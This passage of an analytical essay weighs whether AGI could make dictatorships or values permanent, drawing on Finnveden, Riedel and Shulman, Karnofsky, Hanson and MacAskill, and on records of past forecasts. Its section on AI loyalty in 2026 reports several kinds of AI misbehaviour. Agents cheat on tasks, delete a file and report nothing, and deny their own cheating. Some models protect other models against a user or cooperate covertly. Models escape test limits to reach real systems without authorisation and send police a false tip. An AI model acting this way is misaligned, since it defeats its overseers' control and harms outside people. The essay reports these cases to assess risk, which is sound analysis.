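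Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that if every stable state has become permanently very unlikely, something must be keeping it that way, so society has already stabilised to some degree. They seem to be right, but this answer makes the conclusion much weaker. A lasting and effective ban on dictatorship would now count as a stable feature of society, so the argument no longer gives any particular reason to expect tyranny. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1 percent chance of a permanent tyranny and a 0.3 percent chance of permanent safeguards against one. Society will almost certainly end up with one or the other, but the chance that it will be tyranny is only about one in four. Human extinction would also end the process, without any regime becoming permanent.

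The calculation also assumes that a society can enter a tyranny it can never leave. If society enters a tyranny with probability p each year and leaves it with probability q, then in the long run it spends a fraction p/(p + q) of its time under tyranny. If p is 0.1 percent and q is 1 percent, that is about 9 percent of the time, spread over many separate episodes. If q is instead one in a million, it is 99.9 percent. So the argument can't independently support the claim that AI would make a regime permanent, because it assumes that claim.

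### How loyal AI is in late 2026

The argument depends most on the loyalty of AI systems, and there is much more evidence about that now than in 2022. Gray Swan, a security start-up, publishes safety test results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the example of an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

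On average over 25 such scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Deleting the wrong file is a small matter, but Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the concern that models that cheat in this way would also misbehave where more is at stake. The wide range suggests that developers can reduce cheating a great deal, which is encouraging for anyone who wants reliable AI, including a would-be dictator.

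However, we can't tell from an average whether a committee of copies would be reliable. Gemini 4 Neon's 8 percent could mean that it cheats 8 percent of the time in every scenario. In that case, a majority of nine copies voting independently would choose to cheat only about once in 3,200 decisions. Or it could mean that the model always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the other 23. All nine copies would then cheat in those two, and voting wouldn't prevent it.

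Using models from different developers might not make the errors independent either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests of five somewhat older models from OpenAI and Anthropic. All five broke the rules, in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that all but one cheated. The strictest instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but four models cheated more when told not to. These results show that models from competing companies have a common weakness, though they don't establish that different models fail on the same tasks.

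Supervision by other AI systems has its own problems. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models often didn't admit to cheating when asked, and described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. The scheme in *AGI and Lock-in* doesn't depend on confessions, since testers could run thousands of copies of a suspect system and examine its internal computations. It would be more likely to fail if the supervisors sided with the systems they were supervising. In case studies that Anthropic published in 2026, some models disobeyed a user to protect another model. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #79*, report that OpenAI's agents cooperated covertly before they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. If nine supervising systems can coordinate in secret, their votes aren't independent.

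AI agents have also misbehaved outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data and web access. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of these cases minimal, but according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), it cut off web access in all its internal tests.

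More serious incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where evaluators ask models to break into systems and switch off some of their safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it by mistake.

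Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as those four. In most of those transcripts Claude probably had no chance to reach a real system, so the search probably makes such incidents look rarer than they are when Claude does have that chance. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude might have been able to reach a real system. It found three of the four cases, or about 1 in 47,000 transcripts. If a government ran a million AI agents a day and they misbehaved at that rate, it would have about 21 such incidents daily. The rate should be much lower in ordinary work, and few incidents would endanger a government. But the earlier search missed the fourth case, which suggests that supervisors can overlook serious misbehaviour even when looking for it.

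Most of these systems broke rules to complete a task and didn't turn against the people they worked for. A dictator might not much mind that in a soldier, but it would be a bigger problem in a system that had to respect its founders' rules for a million years, since it might break those rules too if they got in the way of a task. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's scheme can tolerate ordinary mistakes, because it only requires that AI systems never deliberately undermine the institution. They also point out that a dominant institution would have an easier task than today's companies. It could make do with AI of roughly human ability, spend as long as it liked on testing, and ban any more capable but less reliable competitor.

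The evidence from 2026 therefore leaves open whether reliably loyal AI is possible, but it counts strongly against treating loyalty as established. Even if AI is disloyal, regimes won't necessarily keep rising and falling as they did in the past. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that if people deploy AGI widely without solving this problem, misaligned AI systems will probably end up ruling the world. Those systems would have no human master to betray, but they would still have to prevent drift and shared errors among their copies, so their rule might not be permanent.

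## Whether rivalry between powers would keep the future changing

A regime served by perfectly loyal AI could still lose a war. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman set that danger aside by assuming that the countries with most of the world's wealth and military strength act together. If several powers with AGI remain rivals, competition between them might keep bringing regimes down, as it has in the past. Holden Karnofsky, Robin Hanson and William MacAskill have disagreed about whether it would since 2021.

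### Karnofsky's weak point

In 2021 Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a series of blog posts arguing that this could be the most important century in history. One of them, *Digital people would be an even bigger deal*, suggested that a society of people who exist as software could be much more stable than ours. Its members wouldn't have to age or die, and whoever set up their virtual environment could control it for a very long time. Hanson, an economist, criticised this on the blog Overcoming Bias. Karnofsky's follow-up that November, *Weak point in "most important century"*, calls the earlier discussion "pretty hand-wavy" and explains why he still found lock-in plausible.

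Many emperors and dictators must have wanted to keep things as they were forever, and Karnofsky asks why none managed it. Some of the causes Karnofsky gives also appear in *AGI and Lock-in*, whose co-author Jess Riedel wrote informal notes that Karnofsky relied on. Karnofsky also mentions chaos, meaning that governments can't see or control most of what happens in their territory. And most governments today don't want to freeze society, because voters expect them to keep improving it. Technology could weaken both causes. Governments could watch and control far more, and once a society had made most of the improvements available to it, its leaders might prefer to stop changing it.

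Karnofsky thinks technology is much less likely to end competition between societies. An invention that protects a government from its own people does not stop attacks by its neighbours, who may have the same invention. Karnofsky says this was the main point of Hanson's 2021 critique.

The history of empires gives some support to the idea that rivalry would keep the future changing, since Ciliberti used competition with neighbours to explain why an empire's risk of ending stayed the same as it aged. If powers with AGI kept competing in the same way, the historical rate of about one ending per 300 years of rule might be a reasonable starting point for them too.

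Karnofsky gives three reasons why the competition might stop:

- Whoever first automated scientific research could turn a head start of a few months into a technological lead of several centuries, and take control of Earth. There is no sign of aliens who could challenge them.
- The major powers might see this coming and agree to divide up the galaxy, with a commitment never to enter one another's territory.
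- Settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack, so that whoever founded one could keep it.

Only the first of these needs a single winner. Under a lasting treaty or a strong advantage for defenders, several regimes could become permanent side by side. But the peace between them would have to be almost perfect, since a 50% chance of lasting a million years requires a yearly chance of conquest below about 1 in 1.4 million.

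### Constant change with a predictable result

Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future. In "full discretionary lock-in", governments permanently fix whatever features of society they like. In "predictable competitive dynamics", military competition continues and rewards the most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive beings, until they populate most of the galaxy. In "true dynamism", the future stays open, perhaps because people deliberately prevented the other two and enforced some diversity.

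Rivalry between powers might not prevent lock-in. Karnofsky thinks the competitive future is part of Hanson's own picture of the future, in which the population grows until nearly everyone has to work constantly just to survive. Governments in such a world might rise and fall for ever while life stayed much the same under all of them. No regime would be permanent, but the world would still count as locked in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, because an observer could predict how people would end up living.

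Hanson wants people who care about the distant future to think harder about competition. *Long Views Are Competitive*, a post on Overcoming Bias, points out that the longer a species is at a disadvantage to a rival, the less likely it is to survive. The same could be true of a regime that restricts change to protect its values. Suppose the restrictions keep its annual growth rate 0.1 percentage points below that of a rival that starts out the same size. After 1,000 years the rival would be 2.7 times as large, and after 10,000 years about 22,000 times as large.

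On these numbers, a regime could freeze its society for a few centuries with little disadvantage, but not for ten thousand years. But the calculation assumes that growth continues and that size helps in a war. Once the powers had claimed all the territory within reach and run out of things to invent, a cautious regime would stop falling behind. Competition is therefore most dangerous to it before growth ends, and that period could be long or short.

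### Hanson's review of MacAskill

MacAskill argued in *What We Owe The Future* (2022) that one set of values could gain lasting global dominance. AGI systems could copy themselves onto new machines indefinitely, so a ruling ideology could last as long as civilisation does, provided no competing values remained. It could become dominant by conquest, which MacAskill thought might well be the most likely way. It could also spread by attracting immigrants, by helping people survive in new environments, or through faster population growth. A company or international body with AGI might even gain the kind of power the East India Company once had over much of India.

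In his review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson agreed with most of the book but thought it mixed up two very different processes. In one, an immortal power takes over the world and forbids any departure from its values. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition gradually makes the fittest values the most common.

A takeover requires much more than immortality. Immortals could still compete with one another, and Hanson notes that bacteria compete fiercely even though, until recently, people thought them immortal. Immortality doesn't keep values fixed either. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age, but programmers keep changing what it does, and it tends to stop working properly as the systems around it change. A reader replied that firms do age, through arrogance, bureaucracy and complacency.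 That makes them an even less promising model for a permanent regime.

MacAskill's argument requires a power that keeps its values stable and also conquers everyone else. According to Hanson, the only scenario in MacAskill's book that comes close is one associated with Nick Bostrom, in which a single AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity combined. Hanson has long doubted this scenario, which people in the field call "foom". MacAskill wrote that slower scenarios with many AI systems could be dangerous too, but Hanson complained that the book never shows how they would lead to a permanent takeover.

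### MacAskill's answer to the sceptics

*Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's August 2025 essay, has a broader target than Hanson. It responds to the view that the effects of anything we do now will "wash out". Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that contains the essay, says an action washes out by a certain time if it makes no more than a negligible predictable difference to the value of anything after that time.

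Sceptics of this kind often make an exception for human extinction, because it lasts. MacAskill argues that they can't consistently do so. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at about 50 percent. If both chances are 50 percent, the chance that the region stays empty is 25 percent. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here. To call that good for the distant future, a sceptic has to predict that humans would do better than their replacements, which is the kind of prediction sceptics say is impossible.

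This is a good argument against making an exception for extinction. But a more thorough sceptic could agree that the effects of preventing extinction are also hard to predict, so MacAskill still has to show that something else would last. The essay offers seven mechanisms by which it could.

| Mechanism | How it would preserve values | Effect on rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions run by AGI | AI systems enforce a constitution and consult copies of the original system | Could enforce treaties between rivals |
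| Immortality | The same rulers stay in power, perhaps with copies of themselves in every important post | None |
| Designed successors | Parents or governments choose what the next generation will want | None |
| Self-modification | People make their own beliefs unshakeable | None |
| Extreme technological advancement | Eventually no inventions remain that could upset the existing order | Rivals can't leap ahead |
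| Global concentration of power | Nobody outside can force a change | Removes most or all rivals |
| Defence-dominance | Attacking costs far more than defending | Rivals can't conquer one another |

The mechanisms in the first four rows mainly answer Hanson's point about changing values. MacAskill thinks that people under an AGI-backed dictatorship would probably support it sincerely, because someone would have designed them to. Such a regime would not need to spy on its citizens, and it would face none of the hidden discontent that Kuran described. Self-modification could have a similar effect without a dictator. A religious zealot might choose to become certain of their faith whatever the evidence, and others might do the same under social pressure.

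The comparison with firms and nations is a weaker objection to plans like these. General Motors can't ask its founder whether a new policy is what he had in mind, and it can't choose what its next generation of managers will care about. An institution that could do both, and correct errors in its stored records, would be quite unlike any past organisation. Hanson's objection still shows that immortality alone isn't enough, but by 2025 MacAskill was no longer relying on it alone. Whether AI systems can hold their values steady is a separate question, and it remains open because today's models often cheat.

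MacAskill also rejects the sceptic's claim that almost nothing in the past had lasting effects. In a footnote to *Better Futures*, he accepts it only for the sake of argument, because he thinks early inventions made all later technology arrive sooner and so made every later generation richer. That seems right, but it shows only that effects can last for thousands of years, not that a government or a set of values can.

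### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Most of the fall would come from events other than human extinction or AI systems taking power from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If V is the value of the future and C is everything that happens this century, then

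Var(V) = E[Var(V | C)] + Var(E[V | C]),

where E means the average over the possibilities. The left side is the uncertainty we have today. The first term on the right is the uncertainty we should expect to remain in 2100, and the second is the part that this century's events will settle. MacAskill's estimate is that the second term makes up about a third of the total.

A one-third fall in the expected variance of the future's value could come from a one-in-three chance of lock-in, but it could also come from a change that locks nothing in. Suppose the future will be either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0, and the odds are even, so the variance is 0.25. If there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles the matter completely, and otherwise it changes nothing, the expected variance falls by a third. It falls by almost the same amount if this century is certain to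 shift the odds to 79–21 in one direction or the other, even though a good future could then still turn into a bad one or the reverse.

The essay doesn't show how MacAskill reached the figure. It quotes forecasts from the website Metaculus that put the chance of AGI at 77 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2100, and says explosive growth is more likely than not to follow. But it doesn't combine these numbers with a probability that anyone would then make their values last. The estimate is therefore best treated as one informed person's judgement, like Caplan's 5 percent. It also concerns the value of the future, not the survival of any regime, so it can't be converted into a probability that a dictatorship becomes permanent.

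Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the sceptics a similar answer, that values and institutions might become locked in during this century. It comes from the same organisation, so it adds little independent support for the estimate.

### How much a head start is worth

MacAskill thinks a dominant power is fairly likely to emerge even without Bostrom's scenario. During an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, capability would grow faster and faster, so even a small lead could soon become decisive. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, MacAskill described a century of technological progress happening within a decade and thought that even a thousand years' worth was possible. At those speeds, a three-month lead would equal between 2.5 and 25 years of progress at the normal pace. Karnofsky's first reason roughly requires a three-month lead to equal three centuries of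 progress, which would mean progress at about 1,200 times the normal pace.

The same idea can be put in terms of economic output. If two economies follow the same path, but one is L years behind, and output doubles every D years, the leader's output exceeds the follower's by a factor of

2^(L/D).

| The follower is behind by | Doubling every 15 years | Doubling every 3 months | Doubling every month |
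|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 months | 1.02 | 4 | 64 |
| 1 year | 1.05 | 16 | 4,096 |

Hanson also expects very fast growth. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's reply, quotes his forecast that the world economy will probably go through a roughly decade-long transition sometime in the next few centuries. Afterwards it may double every few months, instead of every 15 years as now. At that speed, a country a year behind would have about a sixteenth of the leader's output. But Hanson expects the whole economy to speed up together, because most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy. If rivals can buy or copy each other's advances, none falls a year behind. So Hanson and MacAskill disagree less about how fast growth could become than about whether one country or company could keep the gains to itself.

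A large lead might still not end the rivalry. From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. If progress were ten times as fast, those four years would shrink to about five months, and MacAskill expects human institutions to be too slow to keep up. A government might lose its lead before deciding what to do with it, unless it let AI systems decide. A much weaker country can also deter attack. The US economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous.

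### Is AI capability spreading?

So far, AI developers have found it hard to keep a long lead. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download that did about as well as o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still competing closely. This is some evidence for Hanson's view that advances spread.

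Followers copy the leader quickly today, but this is weaker evidence that rivalry would last if faster growth makes the same delay matter more. Four months is a short delay when the economy doubles every 15 years. If it doubled every month, a country four months behind would have a sixteenth of the leader's output. Followers could keep copying the leader as quickly as they do today and still fall dangerously far behind. The leader would also have more reason to keep its best systems secret, which might lengthen the delay.

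Some resources that AI developers and armies need are much more concentrated than AI models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and in 2022 the United States began restricting exports of such chips to China. Access to space could become even more unequal. In a Forethought podcast episode, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. They also consider whether the country could use this lead to lock its rivals out of space, and how those rivals might fight back.

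A monopoly on launches would matter most if it made nuclear deterrence unreliable. The planned American missile defence system, Golden Dome, includes space-based interceptors. If these could stop nearly every missile, a country with weak conventional forces would lose its best protection against a stronger one. Control of space would make dominance more plausible but not certain, because rivals would have years of warning while the United States built the system, and they could attack satellites or find other ways to deliver a bomb.

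Power could also become concentrated without any country conquering another. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects people to hand over more and more of their decisions to AI systems, and that a few companies currently decide how those systems use their discretion. If rival governments all took advice from AI systems with similar values, they might keep competing while their policies grew more alike. Counting independent countries, as Caplan does, would not show this.

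This partly answers Hanson's objection about takeovers. Neither today's small gaps between developers nor Hanson's own growth forecast rules out a dominant power, but MacAskill hasn't shown that one is likely. The argument that a small lead could produce one still depends on growth becoming extremely fast, the leader keeping its methods secret, and rivals failing to respond in time.

### Permanent regimes without a single winner

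MacAskill's other routes don't depend on a takeover. For example, two countries could agree that all their military and police AI systems would obey a treaty between them, and neither government could then order an attack. Past treaties have usually let countries withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, six months after giving notice, as the treaty allowed. A treaty enforced by AI could be impossible to leave, and by preventing war it might let both regimes last indefinitely.

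Each side would have to be sure that the other's AI systems were loyal to the treaty. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle, given future tools for understanding the inner workings of AI systems. Each side would also have to trust that the other had no hidden systems, which could be harder to check. And a government that expected to grow stronger would have little reason to give up its freedom permanently. Still, MacAskill could point to such a treaty as a route to lasting stability that requires neither foom nor a takeover.

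The route through space settlement depends on defenders having a lasting advantage. On Earth, castles and trenches favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill suggests that the advantage could be permanent between stars, in which case whoever claimed a star system first could keep it. The claims might come early, because launching small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star in the galaxy, and to every other galaxy within reach, would probably take only as much energy as the sun emits in minutes or hours.

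Hanson also imagines wars on this scale in "An Alien War Nightmare", a 2022 post reprinted in the collection *Our Future*. In it, expanding civilisations meet at a border after nearly reaching the limits of technology. The side with more resources nearby would win local fights. If one side could tax its interior heavily and move the proceeds to the border quickly, it might overwhelm the other and keep advancing. But Hanson suspects that moving large amounts of material faster than about 2 percent of the speed of light could take an extremely large amount of resources. That would help defenders, so his own analysis gives MacAskill's route some support.

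In the same post, Hanson warns that fear of such a war could push civilisations to maintain strong central governments long before they met anyone. Rivalry makes conquest possible, but an external threat can also help keep a regime in power, as both Orwell and Herb Kahler, a reader of Caplan's, suggested.

Distance is another obstacle to a permanent regime. In a LessWrong discussion, *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a reader argued that no single culture could stay dominant across many star systems, because messages travel too slowly to stop the settlements from changing in different directions. This is a strong objection for human settlers, since a message takes over four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 to cross the galaxy. It is weaker if every spacecraft carries a copy of the same AI system, because the copies could keep the same values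 without communicating. They would still have to avoid diverging, with nobody close enough to correct them quickly.

Hanson adds in his review that even a power ruling all of Earth's civilisation would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. Nobody has really answered this, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that aliens might end a stable society. But this argument only rules out lock-in that lasts for ever. A regime that lasted a billion years would have held power for about 200,000 times as long as states have existed.

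### Who would protect an open future?

In *What We Owe The Future*, MacAskill argues against locking in any values soon. He proposes a "long reflection", a period of perhaps many centuries in which people are safe from catastrophe and debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. To keep options open in the meantime, he favours free speech, political experiments and possibly international rules to stop any country from becoming too populous, much as antitrust law stops one company from dominating a market. This leads to what he calls the "lock-in paradox", that we need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He expects that without such rules, the winning ideologies will be those that build the greatest military power and suppress their competitors.

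Hanson replies that any body strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself freeze values. He says MacAskill doesn't consider this danger. Competition might also make values converge eventually, but Hanson guesses that central control would do it much faster. He suspects that many people prefer central control because they think they already know the best values and fear that those values would lose out under competition.

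This seems to be the best of Hanson's objections, and the later essay does little to answer it. An international body would need the means to defeat a superpower in order to stop one from growing too strong. *Persistent Path-Dependence* concedes that worldwide institutions, with or without a dictator, could last longer than national ones because they would face no outside pressure to change. Caplan also estimates that lasting totalitarianism would be far more likely in a world with a single country.

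Leaving the powers to compete also has serious dangers. One of them might win outright, or competition might produce the hard-working, aggressive world that Karnofsky described. A compromise would be to give a shared authority one narrow task, such as preventing attacks, and to set a date when its powers expire. MacAskill allows for AI-enforced treaties that don't last indefinitely. But a body that controlled the world's armed AI systems for fifty years could use that time to make sure nobody could take them back.

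## How forecasts from past cases have fared, on AI and elsewhere

Hanson doubts that a single power will dominate, largely because of how earlier periods of growth went, while MacAskill reasons from what AI could do. Lock-in has never happened, so neither method has a track record of predicting it. But forecasters have used both methods on many other things, including building projects and, more recently, AI.

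### Homework, shopping and railways

In 1979, Kahneman and the psychologist Amos Tversky distinguished what forecasters know about a particular case from what they know about how similar cases turned out, and argued that people give the similar cases far too little weight. Kahneman's textbook team is the best-known example, but experiments provide better evidence than a single case.

Yudkowsky describes two experiments in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). In one, people who had planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average, so planning the details had made the forecasts worse. In the other experiment, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline and finished one day before.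 When asked when they usually finished such work, they had correctly answered one day before the deadline.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, found the same optimism in cost forecasts with billions at stake. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects in 20 countries. About nine in ten had cost more than planned. The average overrun was 45 percent for railways, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 percent for roads. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

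Planners can correct for this by adding the typical overrun to their own estimate, but the correction is sometimes too small. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh expected it to cost about £320 million. Consultants using Flyvbjerg's data advised allowing £400 million to be 80 percent sure of staying within budget. The line opened in 2014, shorter than planned, and cost £776 million.

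In all these examples there were many similar cases, and the results arrived within weeks or years, so researchers could check whether past cases predicted new ones. Yudkowsky compares this kind of forecasting to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Someone forecasting how long a traditional empire will last is in a fairly similar position, with the lifetimes of 168 past empires to work from. But no AGI-backed regime has existed yet, and a forecast that one will last a thousand years would take a thousand years to check.

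The experiments show only that people are too optimistic about their own plans, though they are sometimes read more broadly. This is a good reason to distrust a dictator's plan to rule for ever, but a weaker reason to distrust Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, who are judging whether such a plan could work and have no plan of their own.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Hanson applied the outside view to AI in a June 2008 blog post, *Outside View of Singularity*. The post treats the long history of growth as a series of steady periods, each much faster than the last, with sudden transitions between them. Yudkowsky later listed the figures Hanson used:

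| Period | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | 150-fold |
| Farming | 4700 BC | 860 years | 270-fold |
| Industry | About 1730 | 58 years at first, 15 now | 15-fold at first, nearly 60-fold now |

Hanson concluded from this pattern that another transition was perhaps overdue. It would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double in a week to a month. Three speed-ups are little evidence for such a forecast. Dividing today's doubling time of 15 years by the speed-ups in the table (using the later figure for industry) gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months.

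In the same post, Hanson argued that a takeover is unlikely, because the advantage of going first seems to have shrunk with each transition. When groups can't share knowledge, a new discovery spreads only if its owners displace everyone else, but people have become better at sharing. Economies have also become more dependent on one another. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality after the next transition, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

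*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their debate, quotes Yudkowsky's forecast that an AI's abilities would jump locally over weeks or hours, leaving it far smarter than anything else around. In the debate, he accepted that the outside view, which forecasts from similar past cases, works best when the new case has much the same causes as the old ones. But he thought it fails when the causes change. His main example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend, and their brains ran at the same speed throughout. He argued that if minds a million times faster replaced them, progress should speed up.

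The argument that AI would make regimes permanent has the same structure, with rulers' deaths and disloyal soldiers in place of slow engineers. Yudkowsky's point seems right, but he claimed that this kind of reasoning could give only a loose, qualitative answer, such as "faster", not a number. Lock-in depends on the size of the effect as well as its direction. Loyal AI soldiers would probably lower a regime's risk of falling, but the reduction would have to be enormous for the regime to last a million years.

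Hanson was less sure that the old trend would continue than his post might suggest. He told Yudkowsky there was a 25 to 50 percent chance that the series of transitions would not continue roughly as before. They disagreed most over whether a single AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

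Neither man's main forecast has come true so far. The world economy doesn't double every month, and no AI has taken over the world in a few weeks. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* would postpone judgment on most of their disagreements, but another commenter notes that computing power has mattered far more than Yudkowsky's account implied. AI has also required huge investment by companies that sell to the whole world, which is closer to what Hanson expected. This supports Hanson on how AI would develop, but it doesn't show whether a leader could later get far ahead of its rivals.

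### "Reference class tennis"

By 2010 Yudkowsky was objecting to how people used the outside view in arguments. A member of the forum LessWrong had dismissed the idea of an intelligence explosion by classing it with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson classed it with farming and industry, and predicted very fast growth. Yudkowsky replied that he could just as well class it with the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone expecting things to go on as before would look foolish. He called this "reference class tennis". Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had obviously resembled their own examples.

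Yudkowsky also objected that people said "outside view" as if it ended the discussion. Hanson had warned readers to expect "excuses" for why the next transition would be an exception. Yudkowsky thought this made any argument about the details of AI look like self-deception, on the basis of experiments about homework. Hanson replied in the comments that it was unfair to describe him as trying to stop the conversation, since he had spent more time than almost anyone answering Yudkowsky's arguments. He also saw inside and outside views as ends of a continuum, with outside views staying close to features anyone can observe and inside views depending on more theoretical ideas and longer chains of inference. He asked Yudkowsky to look at how well others had done when they relied on theoretical ideas such as "self-improving".

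It is reasonable to ask that a forecast rely on ideas tested on past cases, and the mechanism argument only partly does. Historians have long used ideas such as coups and succession, but nobody has tested "a dominant institution run by loyal AI" on a real case. The record argument, though, is open to the charge that people pick whichever comparison suits them, because empires, dynasties and churches give such different answers.

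In a 2021 Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view". He is happy for them to use reference classes, trends and expert opinion, but wants them to say which one they mean. Otherwise, a hunch that something sounds like science fiction can gain credibility because researchers have tested other methods that go by the same name. One forecasting model even appears on both his list of outside-view examples and his list of inside-view examples. Kokotajlo also thinks past cases help most when there are plenty of them, so he disagrees with the person at the start of the essay who claims that the outside view is the only way to study AGI takeoff because no one has ever seen one.

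He also criticises the common practice of making one estimate from each view and averaging them with weights chosen by intuition. He says that neither forecasting tournaments nor Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the best-known ones, supports this.

In a critical review below the essay, a reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism", which are still useful words. Another commenter kept the terms for a simple contrast between looking at patterns and looking at mechanisms. The reviewer's milder advice was to ask people what they mean, which Kokotajlo called very sensible, though he stood by his own advice. The milder advice seems enough for lock-in, because "empires with a mean lifetime of 298 years" is precise under either name.

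### How forecasters did on AI

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of forecasting geopolitical events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3 percent chance and the experts 8.6 percent.

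Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three benchmarks, or standard tests. On average across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcome a 9.7 percent chance, and the experts 24.6 percent. These mistakes weren't independent, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would probably have got all four questions wrong.

On the full set of 38 questions, individual forecasters of either type failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much better than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. Forecasters who were more accurate on these questions also didn't lean toward any particular view about the risks to humanity by 2100. So we can't settle a dispute about the distant future by asking whoever did best on the near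 future.

People who follow AI closely did better the next time. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close, but they underestimated AI companies' revenue by almost half. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

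In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored forecasts of AI progress and found that they were mostly too cautious (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Many of the forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts that Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the spring of 2026 the panel also forecast the length of software task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The evaluation group METR tracks this length, and a model reached the forecasters' range more than seven months early, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*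 (2026).

| Who made the forecast | What they forecast | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter survey | Score on FrontierMath, a hard maths test, at the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Newsletter survey | Score on Cybench, a hacking test, at the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Newsletter survey | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies at the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
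| Newsletter survey | Americans naming technology as the country's main problem in 2025 | 2% | 0.6% |
| Superforecasters | Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
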